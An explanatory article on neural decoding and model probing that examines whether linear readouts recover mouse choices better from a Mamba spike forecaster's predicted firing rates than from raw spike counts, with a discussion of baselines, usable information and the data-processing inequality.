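# Linear probes on a sequence model's predictions versus its raw inputs: what neural decoding baselines show about probe claims

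## What do neural decoding and model probing each measure?

Neural decoding means predicting something outside the brain, such as a movement, a position or a choice, from recorded brain activity. A researcher records neurons while an animal does a task, notes what the animal did, and fits a statistical model that maps the activity onto the behaviour. Probing applies the same procedure to an artificial neural network. The researcher runs inputs through a trained model, stores the numbers the model computes along the way (its activations), and fits a classifier that predicts some property from them.

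*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) gives a definition that covers both neural decoding and model probing. A system produces activations X in response to a set of stimuli, and the researcher defines target features Y independently of the system. A probe is a supervised model that finds the best mapping between X and Y within a chosen family of functions. Neuroscientists usually call a probe that maps X to Y a decoder.

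The resulting score is harder to interpret than the procedure is to understand. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the classifier, the data used to fit it, the model under study and the data that trained that model, so an accuracy of 75% could partly reflect any of them.

### Spikes, bins and trials

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Decoding studies mostly ignore the shape of a spike and keep its timing. They divide the recording into short time bins and count how often each neuron fired in each bin. *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) uses 50-millisecond bins. A neuron that fires five times a second averages a quarter of a spike per bin, so most of its counts are 0 and the rest are usually 1. The decoder's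 input is a vector, x, that lists the count for every recorded neuron in one bin.

The recordings come from Neuropixels probes, which are electrodes and unrelated to the classifiers also called probes. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018) describes the device as a silicon needle 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section, with 960 recording sites, of which 384 can record at the same time. One needle records hundreds of neurons. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a later version for monkeys, which has 4,416 sites along a 45-millimetre shank but can still record from only 384 at a time.

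The electrodes measure voltages, and spike-sorting software has to work out which spikes came from the same cell. The software can merge two neurons into one or miss some of a neuron's spikes, and the brain's drift relative to the electrodes can cause further errors. So even the "raw" spike counts in a decoding study are already inferred from the voltages.

### Two tasks with a wheel

Both datasets in the spike-forecasting study come from mice that turn a small wheel with their front paws to report what they saw. Each round of the task is called a trial.

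Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain*, showed mice striped patterns on the left, the right, both sides or neither. The mouse earned water by turning a wheel to indicate the side with the higher contrast. If there was no pattern, the correct response was to hold the wheel still for 1.5 seconds ("no-go"). When both sides had equal contrast, the experimenters rewarded left or right at random. The same stimulus could therefore precede a left turn, a right turn or no turn, which lets an analyst separate neurons that respond to the stimulus from neurons that go with the choice. The dataset has 39 sessions from 10 mice, with 9,538 trials and 29,134 neurons.

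The International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a consortium of neuroscience groups, uses a simpler version. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes it for 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A pattern appears on one side of a screen, and the mouse has up to 60 seconds to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel. The mouse can answer left or right, and it gets no reward for staying still. For the first 90 trials, the pattern is equally likely to appear on either side. After that, it appears on one side 80% of the time for blocks of about 50 trials, and the favoured side switches between blocks without warning. On some trials the contrast is zero, so the pattern is invisible and the mouse can rely only on recent trials, but it still chooses correctly 58.7% of the time.

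Minnick and colleagues use 66 sessions from a related IBL collection. Banga, Benson and colleagues recorded that collection for *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (2025), which tested whether ten laboratories could reproduce one another's results. Every laboratory aimed its electrodes along the same line through secondary visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus, so the two datasets differ in the brain areas they cover as well as in the task.

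A mouse's choice is what one might call a hidden decision variable, a quantity behind the behaviour that spike counts do not give directly. It is easy to confuse with related variables, such as whether the mouse will move at all. Steinmetz and colleagues use "choice signal" only for firing that predicts *which* action the animal will take. Neurons with such signals were rare and were found in parts of the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and midbrain, while neurons that fired before a turn in either direction were found nearly everywhere. A three-way decoder on this task (left, right or no turn) can therefore get a good part of its score by telling movement from stillness, which is easier than telling left from right. A decoder on the IBL task does not have this advantage.

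The stimulus is also correlated with choice. IBL mice were correct on 81.4% of trials, so a classifier given only the side assigned to each trial would predict the animal's choice correctly about 81% of the time. Meshulam and colleagues state that their decoding analysis does not separate stimulus from choice.

### The linear readout

The simplest common decoder is a linear readout. It computes

p = softmax(Wx + b)

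where x is the vector of counts, W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per neuron, and b holds one constant per class. Each class gets a score, which is the weighted sum of all the counts plus the constant. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose the scores for left, right and no-go are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the readout's answer is left.

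Fitting the readout means adjusting W and b to give the correct labels in the training data as much probability as possible. Statisticians call this logistic regression. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note the practical advantage that the fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A difference in accuracy between two linear readouts is therefore unlikely to come from one search ending at a poor solution.

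The readout can only add up evidence, so in a two-way decision it cannot identify the cases where exactly one of two neurons fired. No weighted sum of their activity is high when either neuron fires alone but low when neither or both fire.

Even a classifier this simple can overfit. A session in the 2019 Steinmetz data averages 747 neurons and about 245 trials. With one count vector per trial, a three-class readout would have 2,241 weights to fit to 245 labels, and could reproduce nearly all of those labels even if the neurons had nothing to do with the choice. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, recommend limiting overfitting with simpler decoders or regularisation (a penalty on complexity, for instance on large weights). Researchers still need to score the classifier only on held-out data, which played no part in the fitting. Minnick and colleagues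 hold out 20% of the trials, keeping each trial whole. The bins of one trial share a label and probably look alike, so if they were split between the training and test sets, the classifier could label test bins correctly by matching them to training bins from the same trial, without having learned anything about the choice. Meshulam and colleagues rotate the held-out fifth five times, so that every trial is used for testing once.

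The held-out accuracy is then compared with the chance level. If the classes are equally common, chance is one divided by the number of classes, which is 33.3% for left, right and no-go, and 50% for left and right. If they are not, a decoder can beat this figure without using any neural data. The Steinmetz task has 16 possible combinations of contrast, so uniform chance is 6.25%, but Minnick and colleagues report that 26.1% of held-out trials showed no pattern. A decoder that always answered "no pattern" would therefore be right 26.1% of the time, about four times uniform chance. One remedy is balanced accuracy, which Meshulam and colleagues use. It is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. In a two-way task, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however unequal the classes are.

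### Where one can read a sequence model

A sequence model takes an ordered series and predicts what comes next. A language model, for example, receives text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The forecaster in the spike study receives spike counts from the last ten bins, or half a second of activity, and outputs a predicted rate for each neuron, which is its expected spike count in the next bin. The model is a Mamba network, which keeps an internal state and updates it with each new input. Its training penalised only errors in forecasting spikes, so it never received labels for what the mouse did.

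Researchers can attach a probe to such a model's raw input (here the spike counts), its hidden states, or its predicted output. Hidden states are the internal vectors that the network computes between input and output, each 256 numbers wide in this forecaster. Work on language models has concentrated on hidden states. Minnick and colleagues probed the output instead. On one of their two datasets, a linear readout recovered the animals' choices more accurately from the output than from the spike counts.

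This is possible because a linear readout measures how much of the information a weighted sum can extract, rather than how much there is in total. The model computes its rates from those same counts, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the mouse that the counts lack. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the picture.

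Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and had each probe predict what the picture showed. The error was 0.99 at the input, which is close to useless, and fell almost without interruption to 0.31 at the deepest block they list. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel over the whole image, leaving one number per channel. The deepest block has 2,048 channels, while a colour image has three. If they pooled the input the same way, the probe there received only three numbers, and some of the fall in error would come from this difference in probe inputs rather than from the network's processing.

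### What a probe is for

Probing is older in neuroscience than in AI. Ivanova and colleagues trace it to brain-imaging work of the 2000s, beginning with Cox and Savoy in 2003, who classified what people were looking at from activity in their visual cortex. Belinkov's history of probing in AI starts in 2015 with Köhn and with Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, several groups applied the idea to the inner layers of networks, including Alain and Bengio, who described their probes as thermometers placed at many points in a model. It is hard to say how much AI researchers borrowed from neuroscience. The earlier work that Alain and Bengio discuss is all machine learning, so AI researchers may have partly reinvented the method. Deliberate borrowing came later, with Ivanova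 and colleagues and then with He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who argue that interpretability researchers should adopt much of neuroscience's toolkit, including decoding models.

The main lesson Ivanova and colleagues take from neural decoding is that the right design for a probe depends on its purpose. They list five purposes, four of which matter for comparing a model with its input.

- **Predictability.** Can *any* function recover Y from X? For this purpose the probe may be as powerful as one likes. The drawback is what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina": a strong enough classifier could identify objects from the activity of the eye, and nobody would conclude that the eye recognises objects.
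- **Usability.** Could the next stage of the system extract Y easily? Here the probe should imitate that next stage. Many neuroscientists choose a linear readout on the grounds that a downstream neuron roughly takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Ivanova and colleagues call this a reasonable proxy and no more, since much computation in dendrites is nonlinear, and so are most steps from one network layer to the next.
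- **Emergent structure.** Has the system arranged Y in some particular form? The family of functions is now itself the hypothesis, and a simple family makes for a more interesting result. The ResNet-50 curve belongs here: nothing in the training asked the middle layers to be linearly readable.
- **Guiding interventions.** Which pattern of activity should an experimenter remove or alter to test whether the system depends on Y? The probe only finds the candidate, and the experiment that follows does the rest.

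Their remaining purpose is to compare sets of features, for example whether sounds or syntax better explain activity in a language area. For that they prefer an encoder, which reverses the probe and predicts the activity from the features. Steinmetz and colleagues (2019) found their rare choice neurons this way, by testing whether a choice term improved the prediction of a neuron's firing.

### Three claims that one score can suggest

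Someone who reads that a probe recovered a mouse's choice, or a language model's coming answer, could come away believing any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the variable can be decoded, meaning that a classifier predicts it on held-out data better than chance. This claim requires no comparison with the input, and it can be true even if the variable was already easy to decode from the input.

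A stronger claim is that the model has made the variable *easier* to decode than it was in the input. Supporting this claim requires a second probe of the same kind on the raw inputs, and the result holds only for that kind of probe. The model's processing might help a linear probe a lot but not help a more flexible classifier, which could have done the same processing itself.

The third claim is that the system uses the variable. Even highly accurate decoding cannot settle whether it does. In a wheel task much like the two above, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but silencing a patch of cortex biased the animals' choices only when the patch was in a visual or frontal area (*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, 2021).

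The third claim can be true even when the second is false. Object identity is hardly easier to read from the retina than from the image, so the retina fails the second claim, but an animal depends on its retina to recognise anything. In the spike-forecasting study, the third claim is also ambiguous because it could refer to either the mouse, which makes the choice, or the forecaster, which only predicts spikes. An experiment on the forecaster could at most show that it relies on choice-related activity to predict the next spikes. Finding out whether the mouse's brain relies on the same activity to turn the wheel would take an experiment on the mouse.

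## Did predicted firing rates decode mouse choices better than raw spikes?

In their May 2026 study, Minnick and colleagues were interested in closed-loop brain–computer interfaces, which record from the brain and respond in real time, for instance by stimulating it. Such a device often needs to predict what the neurons will do next and identify what the animal is doing. They wanted one network to do both, by training it to forecast spikes and then attaching a small classifier to the forecast.

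On the Steinmetz recordings, a linear readout identified the mouse's response more often from the predicted rates than from the raw spike counts, by 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points depending on how the readout received the counts. On the IBL recordings, it did equally well with both.

### How the forecaster turns counts into rates

The forecaster uses the ten most recent count vectors, x(t−9) to x(t), to predict the next vector of rates, λ(t+1), then moves forward one bin.

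Sessions differ in how many neurons they contain, up to 1,240 in the Steinmetz data, so Minnick and colleagues pad the shorter vectors with zeros and ignore the padding when they compute the error. The network uses the same input weights for every session, even though the neuron in position 12 of one recording is unrelated to the neuron in position 12 of the next. To check whether sharing weights made the forecasts less accurate, they gave the network 256 extra adjustable parameters for each session. Accuracy did not improve (the correlation was 0.497 with the extra parameters and 0.499 without).

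The network has about 1.95 million parameters. Its last step is the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which turns any number z into a positive one, since a firing rate cannot be negative. Training then minimises the Poisson loss, which for one neuron in one bin is

loss = λ − y ln λ

where λ is the predicted rate and y is the count that the electrodes recorded. (The full formula has a further term that depends only on y and so does not affect training.) Suppose a neuron really averages 0.25 spikes per bin. A forecast of 0.25 has an average loss of 0.60, while forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 both average about 0.67. The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the average count to be expected given the history, so training pushes the network towards expected counts and away from guesses of exactly 0 or 1.

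*SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the companion benchmark that describes the forecasters in more detail, excludes stimulus and behavioural features from both the input and the loss. It splits each session by time, with the first 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing.

Minnick and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.18 between a single neuron's predicted rate and its actual spike count. Much of the shortfall is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of a neuron's rate would correlate weakly with counts that are nearly all 0 or 1. *SpikeProphecy* estimates the highest correlation achievable for each neuron from how well separate parts of its recorded activity agree, and the median neuron reached 73.6% of that ceiling. Predicted and actual activity correlated much more strongly when summed over all the neurons in a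 session, at 0.76 on the Steinmetz data.

A regularised linear regression given the same ten bins from every neuron scored 0.02 on a version of the correlation that gives more weight to neurons with more variable counts. Mamba scored 0.50, and repeating the previous bin scored about zero. The comparison somewhat favours Mamba, because it trained on all 39 sessions and each linear model trained on only one. Still, the result suggests that the predicted rates are more than a lightly smoothed copy of the recent counts.

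### The readout and its three raw baselines

To decode behaviour, Minnick and colleagues keep the trained forecaster fixed, run it over a session and collect its predicted rates. They then fit one logistic regression for that session, using the predicted rates λ instead of the counts x. Each regression weight belongs to a particular neuron, so every session needs its own readout, and they have not shown that a readout fitted to one session works on another.

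The readout predicts a class for each time bin, and the trial vote takes the class predicted in most of the trial's bins. Its main target is the mouse's response (left, right or no turn). A second readout predicts the stimulus side, also in three classes, and a third predicts which of the 16 contrast combinations the mouse saw. The 39 sessions supply 1,994 held-out trials, or about 51 each. These trials are a 20% sample of each session and do not follow the forecaster's own split by time, so the forecaster may already have trained on spikes from many of them, which could make the comparison unfair.

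The researchers fit the same kind of classifier to the raw spike counts in three forms.

The single-bin baseline receives x(t), the counts from one 50-millisecond bin. It has a tenth of the history that the forecaster had.

The summed baseline receives x(t−9) + … + x(t), which is each neuron's total spike count over 500 milliseconds. It covers the same history as the forecaster and keeps the number of inputs the same, but it discards the order of the spikes, so a burst at the start of the window looks the same as a burst at the end.

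The flattened baseline receives all ten vectors laid end to end, so it has the full history in order. An average Steinmetz session has about 700 usable neurons, which makes roughly 7,000 inputs. The researchers add a ridge penalty on large weights to limit overfitting with this many inputs.

Both the summed and the flattened versions are matched-context baselines, since they cover the same half second that the forecaster saw.

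### Results on the Steinmetz sessions

The table gives trial-vote accuracy in per cent. The figures for the predicted rates are averages over three training runs of the forecaster with different random seeds.

| Input to the readout | History | Response | Stimulus side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rates (Mamba) | 500 ms | 75.7 | 66.1 |
| Raw counts, single bin | 50 ms | 72.1 | 49.8 |
| Raw counts, ten bins summed | 500 ms | 69.6 | 60.5 |
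| Raw counts, ten bins flattened | 500 ms | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Uniform chance | | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The predicted rates beat every raw baseline on both targets. The 4 to 6 pp gain for the response given in the abstract is relative to the two matched-context baselines (4.4 pp over the flattened counts and 6.1 pp over the summed ones). But the strongest raw baseline for the response was the single bin, and the gain over that was 3.6 pp, or about 72 of 1,994 trials, which is slightly fewer than two per session.

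Minnick and colleagues matched the baselines because comparing a model that saw 500 milliseconds with a decoder that saw 50 would normally give the model an unfair advantage. In this case the matching itself favored the model, because the extra history made the raw decoder worse at identifying the response. Anyone deciding whether to run the forecaster at all would want to compare it with the best raw decoder available, however much history that decoder uses.

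It is a little odd that the single-bin readout won with a tenth of the data, because the flattened readout can reproduce it exactly by setting the weights on the nine older bins to zero. The flattened readout can also reproduce the summed readout by giving all ten bins the same weights, so with unlimited training trials it would fit single bins at least as well as either. But it had around 7,000 inputs and a median of about 162 training trials per session, so it likely overfit. The vote may also help the single-bin readout, since each of its answers uses only 50 milliseconds of data and the vote combines answers from the whole trial.

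The pattern was different for stimulus side, where history raised the raw readout from 49.8% with a single bin to 61.5% with ten flattened bins. The predicted rates added another 4.6 percentage points. If Minnick and colleagues had reported only the single-bin baseline, the predicted rates would have appeared to add 16.3 points, but nearly three-quarters of that gain would have come from history that a plain linear readout can use without a forecaster.

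On the 16 contrast combinations, decoding accuracy averaged 37.6% with the predicted rates and about 35% with the summed spike counts. The paper's headline result excludes this comparison because a large share of the trials showed the mouse no pattern, and much of the gain came from recognising those trials.

### What the calibration and deployment results add

An interface would have to fit its readout at the start of each session, so Minnick and colleagues also measured how many trials that takes. They fitted the readout to growing portions of the training trials, with five random draws for each portion. Accuracy came within 1 to 2 percentage points of its final level with about 120 trials for the response and about 140 for stimulus side. They recommend a calibration block of 100 to 150 trials, or 5 to 8 minutes of the task. That is most of the roughly 162 training trials in the median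 session, and accuracy might have kept rising with more.

The final accuracy for the response in this experiment was 76.9%, 1.2 percentage points above the 75.7% in the main results. The paper attributes the difference to the five draws acting as an implicit ensemble. But an ensemble gains accuracy by combining the predictions of several classifiers before scoring them, and averaging five accuracy scores would not by itself raise the average. Whatever the cause, changing the evaluation procedure raised the score by a third as much as the gain over the single-bin baseline.

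Speed is less of a problem, since in *SpikeProphecy* Mamba processed a batch of 512 windows in 6.4 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, well within the 50 milliseconds before the next bin arrives. Minnick and colleagues did not run the system on a live animal, and they note that the forecast is useful only one step ahead, because the model's predictions drift to the session average within three to five bins when they are fed back as input.

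The passage on deployment contains either an error or text left over from an earlier draft. It states that the trial-vote gain on stimulus side "disappears" and that only a bin-level advantage of 1.5 to 3.5 pp remains. This contradicts the results table, which shows 66.1% against 60.5% and 61.5%, as well as the abstract and conclusion, which both claim a gain of 4 to 6 pp on side. Elsewhere the paper limits the claim to cases where each target has its own dedicated readout, so the deployment passage may date from a draft that obtained the side in another way. The choice of side classifier matters when judging whether the baseline was fair.

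### Do other forecasters give the same gain?

A gain specific to Mamba would be of limited interest, so Minnick and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other forecasting models and one model trained on a different objective.

The Transformer compares all ten bins in the window directly through attention, the mechanism behind most language models, and keeps no running state. The LRU (linear recurrent unit) keeps a running state, as Mamba does, but updates it by a simpler rule that does not change with the input. Like Mamba, both models forecast the next bin from past bins. The remaining model is partly based on NDT2, a published Transformer for neural data. It can use later as well as earlier bins in the window, and is trained with 15% of its input bins hidden.

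| Source of the rates | Seeds | Response | Stimulus side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 3 | 75.7 | 66.1 |
| Transformer | 3 | 75.9 | 66.4 |
| LRU | 3 | 75.5 | 64.7 |
| NDT2-style | 1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

The three forecasters' response scores are within half a percentage point of one another. Across all nine training runs, the lowest response score was 74.8%, above the single-bin baseline's 72.1%, and the lowest side score was 64.3%, above the 61.5% from flattened counts. So the gain does not depend on the architecture or on a favorable random seed. But all nine runs used the same recordings and evaluation, so a flaw in either would affect all of them.

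The NDT2-style model did about 3 pp worse on the response, putting it only 0.6 pp ahead of a single bin of raw counts. The paper suggests that learning to fill in hidden bins may suit this purpose less well than learning to forecast. That is plausible, but unlike the Transformer, the model also uses later bins as well as earlier ones, and the paper does not test the two changes separately. The result also comes from a single run. The model scored almost the same as the LRU on stimulus side, so if the training objective is the cause, it mainly hurt response decoding. The paper does not compare its method with the official NDT2 software or with CEBRA, another widely used method for extracting behaviour-related structure from neural recordings.

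These results can't settle whether better forecasts give better decoding. In *SpikeProphecy* the same three types of forecaster had similar accuracy, between 0.48 and 0.50 on the weighted correlation, which leaves very little variation to compare with the decoding scores. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how the gain changes with forecast accuracy.

### The gain on choice vanished in the IBL data

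The same team then used 66 sessions of IBL recordings, with 7,651 held-out trials. They used the same procedure as before for the readout and the trial-level split. The only raw baseline was the summed one.

For the response, the predicted rates scored 85.1% and the summed counts 85.2%. For the contrast combinations, they scored 59.8% and 59.9%. The predicted rates kept a gain at trial vote only for stimulus side, with 69.2% against 67.1% for the counts, but the raw counts were slightly ahead on stimulus side when scored bin by bin.

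A tie with the summed baseline is a weaker result than it may appear, because summed counts were the worst of the three raw inputs on the Steinmetz response, 2.5 percentage points behind the single bin. The summed baseline alone can't show whether a single bin or the flattened counts would have beaten the predicted rates on the IBL response.

Minnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. IBL trials have longer active windows, and the mouse chooses between only two answers. They argue that ten summed bins therefore already contain enough information to identify the choice, so the forecaster can add little. They expect the side to be different because decoding it requires combining signals spread across many neurons. They believe the forecaster is good at this because shuffling the neurons' activity relative to one another made its forecasts worse.

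Part of this explanation needs adjusting, because a longer trial adds answers to the vote without giving any single answer more context. The summed baseline covers 500 milliseconds in both datasets. The IBL evaluation covers 458,295 bins, or about 60 per trial, which is three seconds of activity. A vote over 60 noisy answers can be highly accurate even if each one is only modestly better than chance, and this could hide a difference between two inputs. But the predicted rates had no advantage on the response at bin level either (62.3% against 62.9%), so the vote can't have removed one.

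The number of possible answers may matter for another reason. The predicted rates may mainly be better at telling movement from stillness, which helps a readout only on the Steinmetz task. If so, the gain on the response should disappear in the IBL data, and it did. This explanation is not from the paper, and overall accuracy cannot test it. Scoring the Steinmetz readouts only on trials where the mouse turned left or right would test it.

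Their account of why side kept its gain is also hard to assess, because side and choice are closely linked in this task. IBL mice answered correctly on 81.4% of trials in the brain-wide recordings described earlier. If a readout identifies the choice 85% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mouse's, then using its answer as a guess about the stimulus side would be right about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.19). This is a rough estimate, and the 81.4% comes from a different set of sessions, but it is higher than either of the side scores. The predicted rates could therefore reach a side score of 69.2% without containing any information about the stimulus beyond the mouse's choice.

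The paper reports two confounds. The IBL result comes from a single training run, whereas the main Steinmetz result averages three. In the Steinmetz experiments, Mamba's side score ranged from 64.6% to 67.3% when only the seed changed. That 2.7 pp range is wider than the 2.1 pp gain on IBL, so another run might have produced a larger gain or none.

The other confound is that the IBL experiment used a different checkpoint (a different trained copy of the model). It was trained on 105 sessions from the Steinmetz and IBL recordings combined, while the main Steinmetz model was trained on only the 39 Steinmetz sessions. As a control, the researchers also tested the combined model on the Steinmetz sessions, where it beat the summed counts by 4.5 pp on the response, 1.0 pp on contrast and 3.8 pp on side. Its gain on the response was smaller than the original model's 6.1 pp and would leave a lead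 of only about 2 pp over the single-bin baseline. But the combined model had no gain at all on the IBL sessions, which suggests that the data or the task, rather than the checkpoint, is the main cause of the difference between the datasets.

Poor forecasting is unlikely to explain why the decoding gain disappeared on the IBL sessions, because the forecasts there were if anything better. In *SpikeProphecy*, a Mamba model trained on the IBL sessions reached a weighted correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on the Steinmetz sessions. The two datasets also differ in the brain areas they cover, the laboratories that recorded them and the number of neurons per session, and one comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of task design.

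### Later work

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to the study or independently repeated its decoding comparison. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang, 2026) cites the study as an example of a forecaster that "also supports a linear behavioral readout", but it models a different kind of recording and does not test the claim. Mostajo-Radji is also an author of the study's companion benchmark. *Stochastic Flow Map for Count Data* (Wei, 2026) uses six of the processed Steinmetz recordings that the study's team released. It trains new forecasters on the same task, predicting one bin from ten, but does not decode behaviour from them.

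The closest outside evidence comes from *NeuroLens* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study with a different aim that followed one mouse over three months as it learned an IBL-type two-choice wheel task. Its model also learns without behavioural labels, but it predicts its own future internal vectors rather than future spikes. Across 14 test sessions, Lyu and colleagues decoded the mouse's choices better from this model than from raw spikes. Their comparison model, a version of the Neural Data Transformer that uses only past activity, also gave better decoding than raw spikes.

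This is evidence that a self-supervised model can improve decoding even in a two-choice task. It does not overturn the IBL result, because the recordings come from one animal and the researchers decoded from internal representations, whereas Minnick and colleagues used predicted rates. The bins were also about 17 milliseconds long, a third of the length in the forecasting study, so a single bin of raw counts would hold fewer spikes and be easier to beat as a baseline.

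## How can a model's output be easier to read than its input?

The forecaster computes its predicted rates only from the recorded spike counts, yet on the Steinmetz recordings a linear readout did better with the rates than with the counts. The forecaster may have done a calculation that a linear readout can't do, or it may have removed noise that a readout trained on few labelled trials can't learn to ignore.

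### Processing cannot add information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a mouse is equally likely to turn left or right, the uncertainty about its choice Y, called the entropy H(Y), is 1 bit. The mutual information between Y and some data X is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The data-processing inequality states that for any function g,

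I(g(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anyone who has X can compute g(X), and so can predict from X anything they could predict from g(X). In the spike study, X is the ten count vectors in the window, g is the trained forecaster, and g(X) is the predicted rates.

Given the inequality, only the comparison with the flattened baseline is puzzling. The single-bin and summed counts omit part of the forecaster's input, so the predicted rates could contain more information about the choice than either. The flattened counts contain all of it, yet the predicted rates still outperform them by more than 4 percentage points on both targets.

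The inequality also leads to the problem of "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues explain that if each stage of a system depends only on the stage before it, any feature that a decoder can find at a late stage can also be decoded from every earlier one. A powerful enough decoder could therefore decode visual features from the retina at least as accurately as from any later visual area.

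Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the same argument to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that also depends on the other words. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words or contexts. Someone with the vectors could then recover the sentence, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that if probing aims to measure mutual information, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

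Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments suggest that probes measure something other than the amount of information in a representation. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Since BERT's vector determines the word, it must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate of that information was lower for BERT, though in Telugu the difference was tiny. In Turkish, the probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. They attribute this to limited training data and ask future researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

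### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. They start by fixing a family of functions, V, that the observer may use. Each function f in the family takes x and gives a probability to every possible label. The V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any function in the family can achieve:

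H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f\[x\](y)

Here f\[x\](y) is the probability that f gave to the correct label. Using logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 1 bit and 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the best function may only be approached.) V-information is the drop in penalty when the observer may look at X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

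If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear readouts, it is the information a linear readout with ideal weights could use.

The standard illustration is an encrypted document. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic. But an ordinary reader, or a program built to process language, can predict the topic from the plain text and can do almost nothing with the encrypted one. If t is the decryption procedure, then

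I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decryption adds no mutual information, but it creates usable information. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this example to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues accept the data processing inequality and conclude from it that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. A unique serial number for each sentence would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors, but would be much less useful.

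V-information depends on the family V. If V also included networks that could run the forecaster's calculation, the flattened counts would be at least as useful as the predicted rates.

The same puzzle arises outside probing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that AlphaZero learned superhuman play from the rules of the game and no human data, although classical information theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. They resolve the conflict by limiting the observer's computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, is how much structure a limited learner can extract from a dataset, without reference to a particular task. A decoding study is about predicting a particular label, so V-information suits it better.

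### A choice that depends on whether two neurons agree

A small example shows how forecasting could create usable information. Suppose neurons A and B each fire or stay silent at random in every bin, with equal probability. The mouse turns left if they did the same thing and right if they didn't. A third neuron, C, fires in the next bin with probability 0.8 if A and B did the same thing and 0.1 if they didn't.

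| A | B | Choice | Best linear threshold on A and B | Predicted rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | left | left | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | right | right | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | right | right | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | left | right (wrong) | 0.8 |

The threshold in the table outputs "right" if at least one neuron fired, which is correct in three of the four cases. No linear threshold is correct in all four, which is the limitation of linear readouts mentioned earlier. Suppose a readout outputs "right" whenever w_A·A + w_B·B + b is above zero. It is correct when both neurons are silent only if b is not positive. It is correct in the two mixed cases only if w_A + b and w_B + b are both positive, which makes their sum, w_A + w_B + 2b, positive. Since b is not positive, subtracting it once can't make that sum smaller. So w_A + w_B + b is also positive, and the readout wrongly outputs "right" when both neurons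 fire.

The usable information is even lower than 75% accuracy suggests. Logistic regression minimises the average penalty, which is lowest here when it gives both choices a probability of 0.5 in every case, because any confidence that lowers the total penalty on three cases raises it by more on the fourth. The linear V-information in the raw pair is therefore exactly zero, even though the pair completely determines the choice and has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

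To predict C well, a forecaster trained on the spikes alone has to output 0.8 after A and B agree and 0.1 after they differ, so it has to compute whether they agreed. A linear readout of the forecast can then identify every choice correctly, with a threshold anywhere between the two rates. A readout of C's actual spikes would be right only 85% of the time (80% of left trials and 90% of right trials), because those spikes include noise that the forecast, which depends only on A and B, does not.

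This only works because the electrodes recorded C. If they had recorded just A and B, whose next spikes are pure chance, the best forecast for each would be 0.5 in every bin, and the output would contain no information about the choice. Forecasting exposes a variable only if it helps to predict the recorded spikes. The output will probably still reflect a choice signal that affects many neurons, but it might miss one confined to a few cells.

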